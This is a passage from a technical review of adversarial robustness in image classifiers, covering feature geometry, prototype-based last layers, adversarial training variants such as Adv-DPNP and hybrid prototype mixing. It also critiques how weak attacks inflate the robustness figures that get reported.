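When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, the features showed no regular structure, but much of the simplex reappeared when they grouped the images by the labels the network gave them after the attack. The mean of the images pushed into a class pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's clean mean. For scale, they note that 0.2 radians is only 11.4 degrees, while the ten class means are 96.4 degrees apart. They call this movement of images from one class's cluster to another's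 "cluster leaping".

Untargeted PGD only raises the loss for the correct class, so it could have pushed the features into empty space instead of making them leap. Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that pushed each class toward the next one in the list, and every attack succeeded. The means of the attacked images' features again had the equal, maximal angles of a simplex, but their lengths differed and the individual features were more scattered. A classifier that rejects inputs whose features point away from every prototype would probably fail to reject many of these images.

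In terms of the basic geometric argument, collapse brings $r$ close to zero, so the margin $D/2 - r$ is nearly as large as it can be for a given $D$. An attack of length 1.74 still crosses this margin, so the network must stretch some perturbations by a factor of at least $D/3.5$, however large $D$ is.

### Compact on clean images and compact under attack

Prototype losses without adversarial training control $\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert$, the distance from a clean image's features to the prototype. Robustness depends on the largest such distance anywhere in the perturbation ball, the set of all images within the budget:

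$$r_\epsilon(x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \mu_y \rVert .$$

If $r_\epsilon(x)$ is less than half the distance from $\mu_y$ to the nearest other prototype, no attack within the budget can change the label under the nearest-prototype rule.

A small example shows how little we can infer about $r_\epsilon$ from the clean distance. Suppose every image consists of two numbers, $x = (0.01y,\ y)$, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Network A computes its only feature as $100x_1$, network B computes it as $x_2$, and both clip the result to $[-1, 1]$. The prototypes are $1$ and $-1$. On every clean image, both networks place the feature exactly on the correct prototype. But an attacker can change network A's decision by moving $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.01, and must move $x_2$ by more than 1 to change network B's. Any statistic that uses only clean features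 has the same value for both networks, although network B withstands perturbations a hundred times larger.

Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, also constructs a counterexample showing that clean geometry cannot guarantee robustness, and reports an experiment consistent with it. The method penalizes the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter during active learning, where the network is used repeatedly to select the next images for people to label. On ImageNet-100, with 60% of the images labeled, the penalty and automatic tuning of its weight raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points on a ResNet-50 and 1.8 points on a ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was close to zero. Alqithami cautions that a low scatter ratio doesn't establish full neural collapse. However, MMC did impose the full simplex, and its accuracy also fell to zero under AutoAttack.

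Adversarial training acts on $r_\epsilon$ more directly, because it trains the network on attacked images. Su and colleagues trained networks this way until the networks classified every training image correctly, both clean and attacked. The features of clean and attacked images collapsed onto the same simplex, though those of attacked images stayed more spread out around its corners. A nearest-mean classifier on these features was therefore robust too, at least against the attack used in training.

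Attacked test images formed no simplex, and robust accuracy on the test set was below 40%. Compactness over the perturbation ball, like compactness on clean images, does not necessarily carry over from the training set to test images. Even on the training set, PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum in $r_\epsilon$, because its search can miss the true maximum.

Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with TRADES, which trains the network to give similar predictions on clean and attacked images. Both parts of its loss approached zero. But by the measure of collapse, the features were about ten times as spread out as with standard adversarial training, and they did not approach a simplex.

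| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Collapsed | Scattered around the means of wrong classes | No |
| Adversarial | Collapsed | Collapsed onto the same simplex, with more spread | Yes |
| TRADES | No simplex, about ten times the spread | No simplex, about ten times the spread | Yes |

The ordinary networks and the TRADES networks show, respectively, that collapse on clean images is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. The TRADES result is consistent with the condition on $r_\epsilon$, which is sufficient but not necessary because features can lie far from their class mean, and move a long way under attack, without crossing a boundary.

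### Nearest-mean classifiers on earlier layers

Su and colleagues also found that in ordinary networks, the features of clean images become more compact from layer to layer. In the early layers, the features of attacked images were just as compact, and the two diverged only in later layers. They then computed class means at each layer and classified images by the nearest mean. At early layers, this classifier labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, on both training and test data, while the full network got all the attacked training images wrong.

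PGD had attacked the output of the full network, so the early-layer classifier was tested on images made to fool a different classifier, much like the transferred images in the tests of HCP and ROCC. The 40% is therefore not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attacker who knew about the early-layer classifier would push the early features toward a wrong class mean. Su and colleagues found that the early layers of adversarially trained networks scored lower on the attacks against those networks, and they warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The experiment does suggest that an ordinary network amplifies the perturbation layer by layer, with most of the increase in the later layers.

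### Related classes in robust networks

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021), Bai, Yan and colleagues looked for a different kind of clustering, in which related classes group together. They made each trained network linear by removing its activation functions and batch normalisation and replacing max pooling with average pooling. This gave each class one fixed vector of weights on the pixels. They then computed the cosine between the vectors of every pair of classes.

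In networks with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the cosine was close to 1 for two animals or two vehicles, and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. Ordinary networks showed no such clear grouping. In the feature space of the unsimplified networks, the means of related classes were also closer together. The grouping also appeared in a linear classifier, where the simplification changes nothing. With adversarial training, that classifier had 29.2% clean accuracy and 20.8% under PGD, compared with 39.5% and 4.4% with ordinary training.

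This arrangement is closer to the tree of prototypes that Pang and colleagues proposed in 2019 as an alternative to the simplex. It is not a simplex itself, which conflicts with the result from Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. The difference may come from the length of training. Su and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, until the networks fitted every attacked training image, while Bai and colleagues trained for 200.

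Bai and colleagues tested whether more grouping would help by adding a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty pulls the outputs for related classes toward a common mean. The table gives results in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. "Best" is the most robust network saved during training, and "last" is the network at the end.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
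|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, best | 84.2 | 50.1 | 46.6 |
| … with grouping penalty, best | 85.4 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| Adversarial, last | 84.3 | 46.5 | 41.9 |
| … with grouping penalty, last | 85.5 | 47.8 | 43.2 |

Bai and colleagues emphasise the gain of 1.3 points for the last network. For the best network, which a practitioner would use, the gain was 2.4 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, which is small enough to be chance variation between training runs. Clean accuracy rose by more than a point, with almost no extra training time.

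Robust networks group related classes, but adversarial training could produce both the grouping and the robustness, so this observation does not show that grouping makes networks robust. Under untargeted PGD, the robust network confused animals with other animals, but attacks almost never turned a vehicle into an animal. A network that has to allow for such confusions during training may place the confusable classes near each other. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the grouping. The grouping penalty comes close to such an experiment, and its effect under AutoAttack was small. The comparison also did not test grouping without adversarial training, because every network in it was trained on attacked images.

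### Geometry as a diagnostic

A geometric property might indicate which networks are robust even if it does not cause robustness. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tested this idea on 48 small fully connected networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 had adversarial training, with three random starts for each combination of three single-step attacks and five attack budgets.

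They compared the penultimate-layer features of 1,000 clean test images with those of the attacked versions, after reducing both to three dimensions. They used three measures:

- Normalised displacement is the average distance that an attack moves the features, divided by the median distance between two clean images. Dividing in this way removes the effect of the scale of feature space.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how different the clean and attacked features are as two clouds of points, without matching individual images.
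- Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among their ten nearest clean neighbours.

Ismalej and colleagues report that defences can rank in opposite orders on geometry and accuracy. The network they call $\ell_\infty$-trained lost the least accuracy under the attack used in its training, but it ranked last among the defended networks on the geometric measures, with only 30% neighbour recovery at the largest budget, 32/255. The next table shows part of the comparison at that budget.

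| Training | Accuracy lost under its own training attack | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 32.6 points | 0.206 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 17.3 points | 72.1 points | 0.300 |

Accuracy and displacement rank the networks differently mostly because the attacks were unequal. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues label $\ell_\infty$ changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by that much, and the others in proportion to their gradients. At the largest budget, its perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.64, compared with 2.63 for FGSM. When all the networks are tested with FGSM, both measures give the order in the table, but the size of the benefit still depends on the measure. Training on the $\ell_\infty$ attack reduced displacement 55% as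 much as training on FGSM did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much.

Ismalej and colleagues compare rankings but do not fit or test a predictive model, so it is still unknown how well these measures would predict the robustness of a new network. They acknowledge that using small networks, MNIST and single-step attacks limits what they can conclude.

The measures also depend on the attack, as robust accuracy does. If an attack fails because the gradient vanishes, the features hardly move and the network looks stable. The cross-entropy attack that left MMC with 89.5% accuracy would probably have moved the features only slightly.

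The attack that moves the features further is not always the stronger one. *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, compared 100-step PGD with LAFEAT, an attack that also uses the features of intermediate layers, on ResNet-18 networks with four kinds of adversarial training. LAFEAT moved the features less on average and left more images near the correct class mean at each layer, but it caused more errors. With standard adversarial training, accuracy was 38.8% under PGD and 37.1% under LAFEAT. With MART, a variant that puts more weight on misclassified images, the figures were 44.7% and 40.4%.

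Jin and colleagues responded by penalizing the spread of features within each class during adversarial training and searching more widely for training perturbations. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.0% to 42.5% on the ResNet-18 but fell from 44.2% to 44.1% on a larger WideResNet. Because they made both changes at once, the gain on the smaller network can't be credited to the penalty alone.

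*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compares networks by their sensitivity to small, smooth input perturbations chosen to bring out differences between them. On held-out images, these perturbations distinguished ordinary CIFAR-10 networks from networks trained with PGD, TRADES or MART better than three control methods did. They hardly distinguished PGD training from MART.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the shape of each class in pixel space. They start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network assigns the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. From many such images they compute an effective dimension,

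$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal axes of the collection. If the images vary equally in $n$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $n$. For an ordinary WideResNet with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robustness, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, it was about 10. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so an attacker never has far to go. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises to its maximum.

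Across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and ImageNet networks followed the same trend. Even the most robust networks had far higher dimensions than real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires a low dimension, but their evidence from trained networks is correlational, and the confidence threshold may contribute to the correlation. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 90% therefore selects images on which a robust network is unusually confident, but images that are typical for an ordinary network. Researchers would have to train networks to have a lower dimension and then attack them to learn whether the lower dimension itself makes them robust.

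## 2020 to 2026: prototypes combined with adversarial training

After the retests of 2020, some researchers began combining prototypes with adversarial training instead of proposing them as a replacement for it. They train the network on attacked images as usual and use an extra penalty or a different last layer to shape the feature space. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists penalties on features among the common parts of an adversarial training loss.

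A fair test of adding prototypes compares the same network under the same adversarial training, with and without them, on both robust and clean accuracy. The reported gains in robust accuracy are often only one or two percentage points, and testing with a slightly weak attack can produce a gain that small.

Adding adversarial training does not guarantee that the reported robustness is real. ClusTR combined with QTRADES, a single-step form of adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 74.0% on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. RobustBench lists a ClusTR network with the same clean accuracy as the combined method, 91.03%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. RobustBench gives its architecture as WideResNet-28-10, which is larger than the ResNet18 in the ClusTR paper's comparison. The network may have overfit to single-step attacks, a problem Mądry and colleagues found in 2017.

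### Where adversarial training stands

The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a very large WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million added synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' earlier network had 44% robust accuracy. More data accounts for much of the progress. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, trained without extra images, has 57.14% robust accuracy, while a 2023 network with the same architecture, trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 70.69%.

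On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the top RobustBench entry in Bunzel's survey of July 2026 has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The newest model in that survey dates from 2024, and the leaderboard does not include every model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy under AutoAttack, using a billion-parameter model and a billion-image dataset.

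Bunzel's figure for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, 75.28%, needs a correction. That model uses MeanSparse, an add-on for finished networks that removes small deviations of their internal features from the mean. The operation gives attacks a poor gradient. Testers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome step when computing the gradient. RobustBench gives robust accuracies before and after this change, on its CIFAR-10 list and on its CIFAR-100 list:

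| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to add one to two points each time, but under the better attack the network scored slightly lower than it had without MeanSparse. The top ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be too high as well.

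### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, kept the last layer's learned weights but removed the effect of length. They divide the features and each class's weight vector by their own lengths and drop the offsets. The score of class $k$ is then $\cos\theta_k$, the cosine of the angle between the features and the class's weights. Because all the vectors now have length one, the highest cosine belongs to the nearest weight vector, and the weights act as learned prototypes on a sphere. The training loss also asks for a margin $m$ between the correct class and the others:

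$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}} .$$

On CIFAR-10 they set the scale $s$ to 15 and the margin to 0.2.

They mainly argue that normalisation makes the attack used during training more effective. In a last layer without offsets, changing the length of the feature vector never changes the predicted label, so an attack that changes the length is partly wasted. With normalised features, the attack can change only the angle. They tested this on a network with ordinary training by normalising the features in the attack's objective. Two-step PGD then reduced accuracy to 33.8%, compared with 50.4% without normalisation. They also argue that normalisation makes training focus on hard examples, since the network can no longer lower its loss by lengthening the features of easy ones.

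The next table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 at a budget of 0.031, first without hypersphere embedding and then with it. Adversarial logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. The feature attack targets the network's features, and FAB is the boundary-seeking attack from AutoAttack.

| Adversarial training | Clean | PGD-20 | Feature attack | FAB |
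|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with PGD | 86.8 → 86.2 | 54.0 → 59.4 | 52.4 → 52.9 | 51.2 → 54.5 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 87.2 → 89.9 | 52.3 → 57.7 | 49.6 → 48.6 | 50.5 → 51.9 |
| TRADES | 84.6 → 84.9 | 56.5 → 62.0 | 55.1 → 58.1 | 53.6 → 53.5 |

The gain of more than five points under PGD does not hold reliably under the other two attacks, probably because the PGD attack in the table used the bare cosines as logits, without the scale $s$. An attack on the cross-entropy moves toward each wrong class in proportion to its probability. If the nearest wrong class has a cosine of 0.5 and the other eight have 0, the nearest class gets only 17% of the total weight without the scale, so the attack moves mostly toward classes it has little chance of reaching. With $s = 15$, the nearest class gets 99.6%. The logits in MM-LDA and MMC had also made attacks less effective, but because they were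 too large rather than too small.

Pang and colleagues ran the corrected attack themselves, with the scale and margin in the objective. Under 500-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 52.5% instead of 57.6%. Without hypersphere embedding it was 51.6%, so the gain from the embedding shrinks from six points to about one. Their results for normalising features and weights separately fit this explanation. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 54.5% with only the features normalised, 53.9% with only the weights normalised and 59.0% with both. If only one is normalised, the length of the other can still give the logits a useful scale.

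Hypersphere embedding helped little against gradient-free attacks. Under 80 iterations of SPSA, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, and lowered it by 1.3 points with logit pairing. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 60.3% to 61.8% and its accuracy under 50-step PGD from 31.4% to 39.9%. If the PGD attack also used bare cosines, the 39.9% figure probably overstates the model's robustness.

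On RobustBench, the WideResNet-34-20 with hypersphere embedding has 85.14% clean and 53.74% robust accuracy. The same architecture reached 85.34% and 53.42% with ordinary adversarial training stopped before the network overfitted, and 86.43% and 54.39% with better-tuned training settings. Hypersphere embedding adds almost no training time, but it improves robustness no more than these training choices do. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds further penalties on angles to the method.

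### Adv-DPNP

Center loss keeps one set of vectors as class centres and another as the weights of the last layer, and nothing forces the two to agree. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, use a single learned vector $\mu_k$ per class for both purposes. They call the method Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes, or Adv-DPNP. At the start of every epoch, the training program rescales the prototypes to a common length $\alpha = 40$. The network's probabilities are

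$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{\mu_k \cdot \phi(x)/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j \cdot \phi(x)/\alpha}} .$$

With prototypes of equal length, this again amounts to the nearest-prototype rule.

The loss combines cross-entropy with three other terms. The first pulls features toward the prototype of their class, as center loss does:

$$\ell(x) = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \frac{\lambda_P}{2} \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2 .$$

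It applies to both the clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$. As in MM-LDA, the pull from cross-entropy alone would nearly vanish long before the features reached their prototype.

Another term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival $\mu_{k^*}$, the "negative" prototype in the method's name:

$$L_N = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \sum_i \big| \mu_{k,i} - \mu_{k^*,i} \big|^{1/2},$$

where $i$ runs over the coordinates of feature space. The square root makes the push strongest in coordinates where the two prototypes nearly agree. The repeated rescaling keeps the prototypes from drifting outward forever.

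The last term is the penalty from TRADES, written as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The full loss over $N$ images is

$$L = \lambda_N L_N + \frac{1}{2N} \sum \Big[ \ell(x) + \ell(x') + \lambda_C\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big) \Big] .$$

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues use both clean and attacked images to train the feature extractor, but they block the gradient from attacked images to the prototypes so that attacks cannot displace the class centres. Attacked features then have to move toward prototypes that the clean images set. Attacked images still have some influence on the prototypes, because the published algorithm includes the TRADES penalty in the prototype update. Even with the gradient through $p(x')$ blocked, the value of $p(x')$ affects how the prototypes move.

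### What Adv-DPNP adds

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 110 epochs, using ten-step PGD at 8/255 for adversarial training. Accuracies are in percent. "Corrupted" is the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of non-adversarial damage, such as blur and noise, at five severity levels. The scatter columns give the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter for images attacked with 20-step PGD. Lower values mean more compact and better-separated classes.

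| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | Auto-Attack | Corrupted | Scatter, attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | Auto-Attack | Scatter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.597 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 0.114 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 0.161 | 57.9 | 25.0 | 0.041 |
| … with hypersphere embedding | 80.3 | 47.3 | 73.2 | 0.271 | 57.1 | 25.7 | 0.043 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 49.0 | 73.8 | 0.254 | 58.0 | 25.1 | 0.049 |
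| MART | 79.6 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 0.189 | 53.6 | 25.6 | 0.038 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6 | 49.2 | 76.7 | 0.084 | 59.8 | 25.4 | 0.029 |

Adv-DPNP was more accurate than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by 0.9 points on clean images, 1.0 under AutoAttack and 0.6 on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, it gained 1.9 points on clean images and 0.4 under AutoAttack, where hypersphere embedding and MART did slightly better. Under AutoAttack, it beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points, or 18 of 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. At perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, it beat plain adversarial training under AutoAttack by half a point or less.

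These gains are small, but the robustness looks genuine. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 4.5 points more than 20-step PGD did, almost the same gap as for plain adversarial training. Increasing PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a point, and large perturbation budgets brought it to zero. An adaptive attack on the full training loss left accuracy at 53.4%, almost the same as the 53.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy. Like Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack on MMC, the adaptive attack rewards movements that bring no wrong class closer, but AutoAttack's ratio attack makes up for this weakness.

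Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also report better resistance to attacks in norms the networks had not trained on. Under an $\ell_1$ attack on CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP had 55.1% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for plain adversarial training. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the gain was 0.4 points. The $\ell_1$ attack was probably weak, because the undefended network still had 40.8% accuracy under it, compared with 0.04% under the $\ell_2$ attack.

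The prototypes' contribution to the improvement in clean accuracy is harder to determine. Plain adversarial training uses only attacked images, while Adv-DPNP also computes cross-entropy on clean ones, which could raise clean accuracy even without the prototypes. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not compare Adv-DPNP with the same loss with $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_N$ set to zero. They also did not test the terms one at a time or let attacked images move the prototypes. They chose the weights of the terms with a small search on each dataset, but ran the competing methods with the settings from the papers that introduced them.

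Other changes to adversarial training can achieve higher accuracy than Adv-DPNP. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from 2022 that was trained with improved data augmentation and no extra data. It has 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy, which are 1.1 and 3.3 points higher than Adv-DPNP's.

### A better geometry for one more point

Adv-DPNP changed the network's geometry much more than its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between a prototype and its nearest rival was 95.3 degrees, close to the 96.4 degrees of a perfect simplex. The corresponding angle for the class weights of the plain adversarially trained network was 73.9 degrees. Adv-DPNP also roughly halved the scatter ratio on attacked images, from 0.161 to 0.084, while robust accuracy rose by one point. TRADES had three times the scatter of Adv-DPNP and nearly the same robust accuracy, which agrees with Su and colleagues' finding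 that TRADES can make a network robust without collapsing its features.

These measurements use attacked images, which addresses the objection that the earlier losses controlled only clean features. But the average scatter within a class can fall without helping images near a decision boundary. For example, training can reduce scatter by pulling features that were already safe closer to their prototype, which changes no predicted labels. The scatter was also measured on PGD images, and AutoAttack finds perturbations that PGD misses.

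The features are also farther from their prototypes than the angles might suggest. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the distance $D$ from a prototype to its nearest rival was on average 1.68 times the mean distance from the class's features to the prototype. A typical feature vector is therefore at a distance $r$ of about $0.6D$ from its own prototype, which makes the margin $D/2 - r$ from the basic geometric argument negative. The network can still classify such an image correctly, because the features may be short of the prototype or off to the side rather than towards a rival. The ReLU at the end of a standard ResNet-18 could be part of the reason for the large distances, because prototypes more than 90 degrees apart must have some negative coordinates and the ReLU's outputs cannot be negative.

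### Hybrid prototype mixing: the case for distances

Adv-DPNP requires training the whole network. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) instead takes networks that others have already trained adversarially, freezes their feature extractors and replaces only the step that turns features into a label. He argues that a linear last layer is needlessly sensitive to changes in the features, and that distance-based scores are less sensitive.

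Let $z$ be the features of an image, $e$ the change that an attack makes to them, and $w$ a class's weight vector. The linear score $w \cdot z$ changes, relative to its original size, by

$$S_{\text{lin}} = \frac{|w \cdot e|}{|w \cdot z|} = \frac{\lVert e \rVert\, |\cos\gamma|}{\lVert z \rVert\, |\cos\theta|},$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between $e$ and $w$, and $\theta$ the angle between $z$ and $w$. For a prototype $\mu$ at an angle $\theta'$ to $z$, the triangle inequality limits the relative change in distance:

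$$S_{\text{dist}} \le \frac{\lVert e \rVert}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert} \le \frac{\lVert e \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert\, |\sin\theta'|} .$$

The last step holds because $z$ is at least $\lVert z \rVert\,|\sin\theta'|$ away from every point on the line through the origin and $\mu$. The linear score is therefore at least as sensitive whenever $|\cos\theta| / |\sin\theta'| \le |\cos\gamma|$. In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes $\cos\theta$ close to 0 and $\sin\theta'$ close to 1, so the condition nearly always holds. Features are not random, but Wang's measurements on ImageNet are consistent with this. In a ResNet-50, the average angle between features and weights was 66.8 degrees for the correct class and 90.0 degrees for the others.

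Wang argues that sensitivity magnifies attacks but also helps a linear layer pick up small but real differences between classes. He expects a plain distance layer to be robust but poor at telling many classes apart.

The algebra is correct, but relative sensitivity does not determine the label, which depends only on differences between scores. Adding 1,000 to every linear score makes $S_{\text{lin}}$ tiny but changes no decisions, even under attack. If the class weights all have the same length and also serve as the prototypes, the linear rule and the distance rule give every feature vector the same label, however much their sensitivities differ. Wang acknowledges that his analysis covers individual scores and that the effect on the final prediction is an open question.

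He also tested a ResNet-34 with ordinary training against the PGD variant from AutoAttack. Under a small perturbation, the network loses its accuracy with a linear layer but keeps much of it with a distance layer. This result calls for caution because MMC withstood the cross-entropy version of that attack but failed completely under the difference-of-logits-ratio version.

### How the mixing works

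Hybrid prototype mixing is meant to combine the two kinds of layer. For each batch of images, it builds a new set of prototypes from two sources.

The dataset centroids $G_k$ are a running average. During fine-tuning, each mini-batch updates them with the class means $M_k$ of its features, computed from the true labels:

$$G_k \leftarrow \lambda G_k + (1-\lambda) M_k,$$

with $\lambda = 0.98$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. True labels are not available at test time, so the centroids then stay fixed.

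The original linear layer gives each image in the current batch a provisional label, and the batch centroid $B_k$ is the mean feature vector of the images given label $k$. Choosing a label has no useful gradient, so Wang trains with a straight-through estimator, which uses the hard labels to compute the output and the softmax probabilities to compute the gradient.

A learned linear map then mixes the two centroids of each class into a hybrid prototype, and the final score is minus the distance to it:

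$$H_k = G_k W_G + B_k W_B + b, \qquad \text{score}_k = -\lVert z - H_k \rVert .$$

If no image in the batch receives label $k$, the formula makes $B_k$ zero. With 1,000 classes and batches of 64, this happens to at least 936 classes in every batch. If only one image receives label $k$, $B_k$ is that image's own feature vector. If the prototype were 80% dataset centroid and 20% batch centroid, that image would be a fifth closer to the prototype of its provisional class than to the dataset centroid. The linear layer's choice can therefore bias the final comparison toward the class it chose, and an attacker who changes that choice shifts the bias toward a wrong class.

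Wang found this weakness in preliminary experiments. With batch centroids alone, the network looked robust only because the hard labels masked the gradient. Adversarial images made for the original linear layer also fooled the new classifier. He added the dataset centroids because an attack on the linear layer cannot move them.

### Results of the mixing

Fine-tuning took one epoch on CIFAR-10 and two on the other datasets, with ten-step attacks on the training images. The table gives percent accuracy before and after the change, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

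| Dataset | Adversarially trained network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.9 → 91.8 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| | WideResNet-70-16, with synthetic data | 93.4 → 92.0 | 71.3 → 72.9 |
| | WideResNet-70-16, without | 85.3 → 82.8 | 58.0 → 63.6 |
| | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 → 91.9 | 74.1 → 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 73.1 → 72.9 | 38.6 → 39.4 |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | 73.6 → 73.6 | 42.7 → 43.1 |
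| | WideResNet-34-20 | 65.9 → 65.9 | 31.5 → 33.3 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.5 → 78.0 | 58.3 → 60.6 |
| | ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse | 77.8 → 76.1 | 58.5 → 60.5 |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 72.8 → 68.4 | 48.1 → 49.6 |
| | ViT-B | 68.0 → 67.7 | 33.0 → 35.7 |

Measured robustness rose for all eleven networks. The largest CIFAR-10 network reached 76.4%, which would be almost three points above the best figure on RobustBench. The method usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. For the ConvNeXt-T, clean accuracy fell by 4.4 points while accuracy under attack rose by 1.5.

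Wang removed parts of the method from the ImageNet Swin-L to see which ones mattered:

| Last layer | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5 | 58.3 |
| Full hybrid mixing | 78.0 | 60.6 |
| Without dataset centroids | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| Without the learned mixing | 78.2 | 58.8 |
| Distance scores only | 76.5 | 55.1 |
| Full mixing, but with inner products instead of distances | 73.1 | 55.3 |

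A plain distance layer lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points. This is hard to reconcile with the sensitivity argument, under which the linear layer should be most fragile when there are many classes and feature dimensions. Wang attributes the drop to the plain distance layer not separating 1,000 classes well enough. That is plausible, given its lower clean accuracy, but it also means that lower sensitivity is not enough to make the classifier more robust. On CIFAR-100, putting a plain distance layer on the WideResNet-28-10 raised accuracy under the cross-entropy attack by 4.6 points. The full method gained only 0.8 points on the same network under Wang's complete set of attacks.

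### How far to trust the gains

Wang recognised that standard attacks would overstate the method's robustness, and he designed a protocol called the mixed surrogate attack. It runs AutoAttack's PGD variants against two substitute models and then tests the resulting images on the real one:

1. The original linear layer. Changing its provisional labels causes abrupt shifts in the batch centroids.
2. A smooth copy of the full method, which uses softmax probabilities in place of hard labels, so that the gradient matches what the copy computes.

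Square Attack then queries the real model directly.

Wang's protocol sensibly includes adversarial images made for the underlying network, and hybrid mixing withstood them. The same kind of attack revealed a weakness in a similar add-on listed by RobustBench, a layer based on differential equations. That layer appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.56% to 71.28%, but adding images made for the underlying network reduced it to 64.20%.

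Other choices also weakened the evaluation. Wang had limited computing power, so he cut the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. On 2,500 images, the CIFAR-100 gains of 0.4 and 0.8 points are about 10 and 20 images. He applied the same limits to the original networks, whose accuracies came out about half a point above their RobustBench values. But 40 steps may be nearly enough for an ordinary network and too few for one whose output changes abruptly whenever a provisional label changes. He also defines the final result as the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Taken literally, this is more lenient than AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

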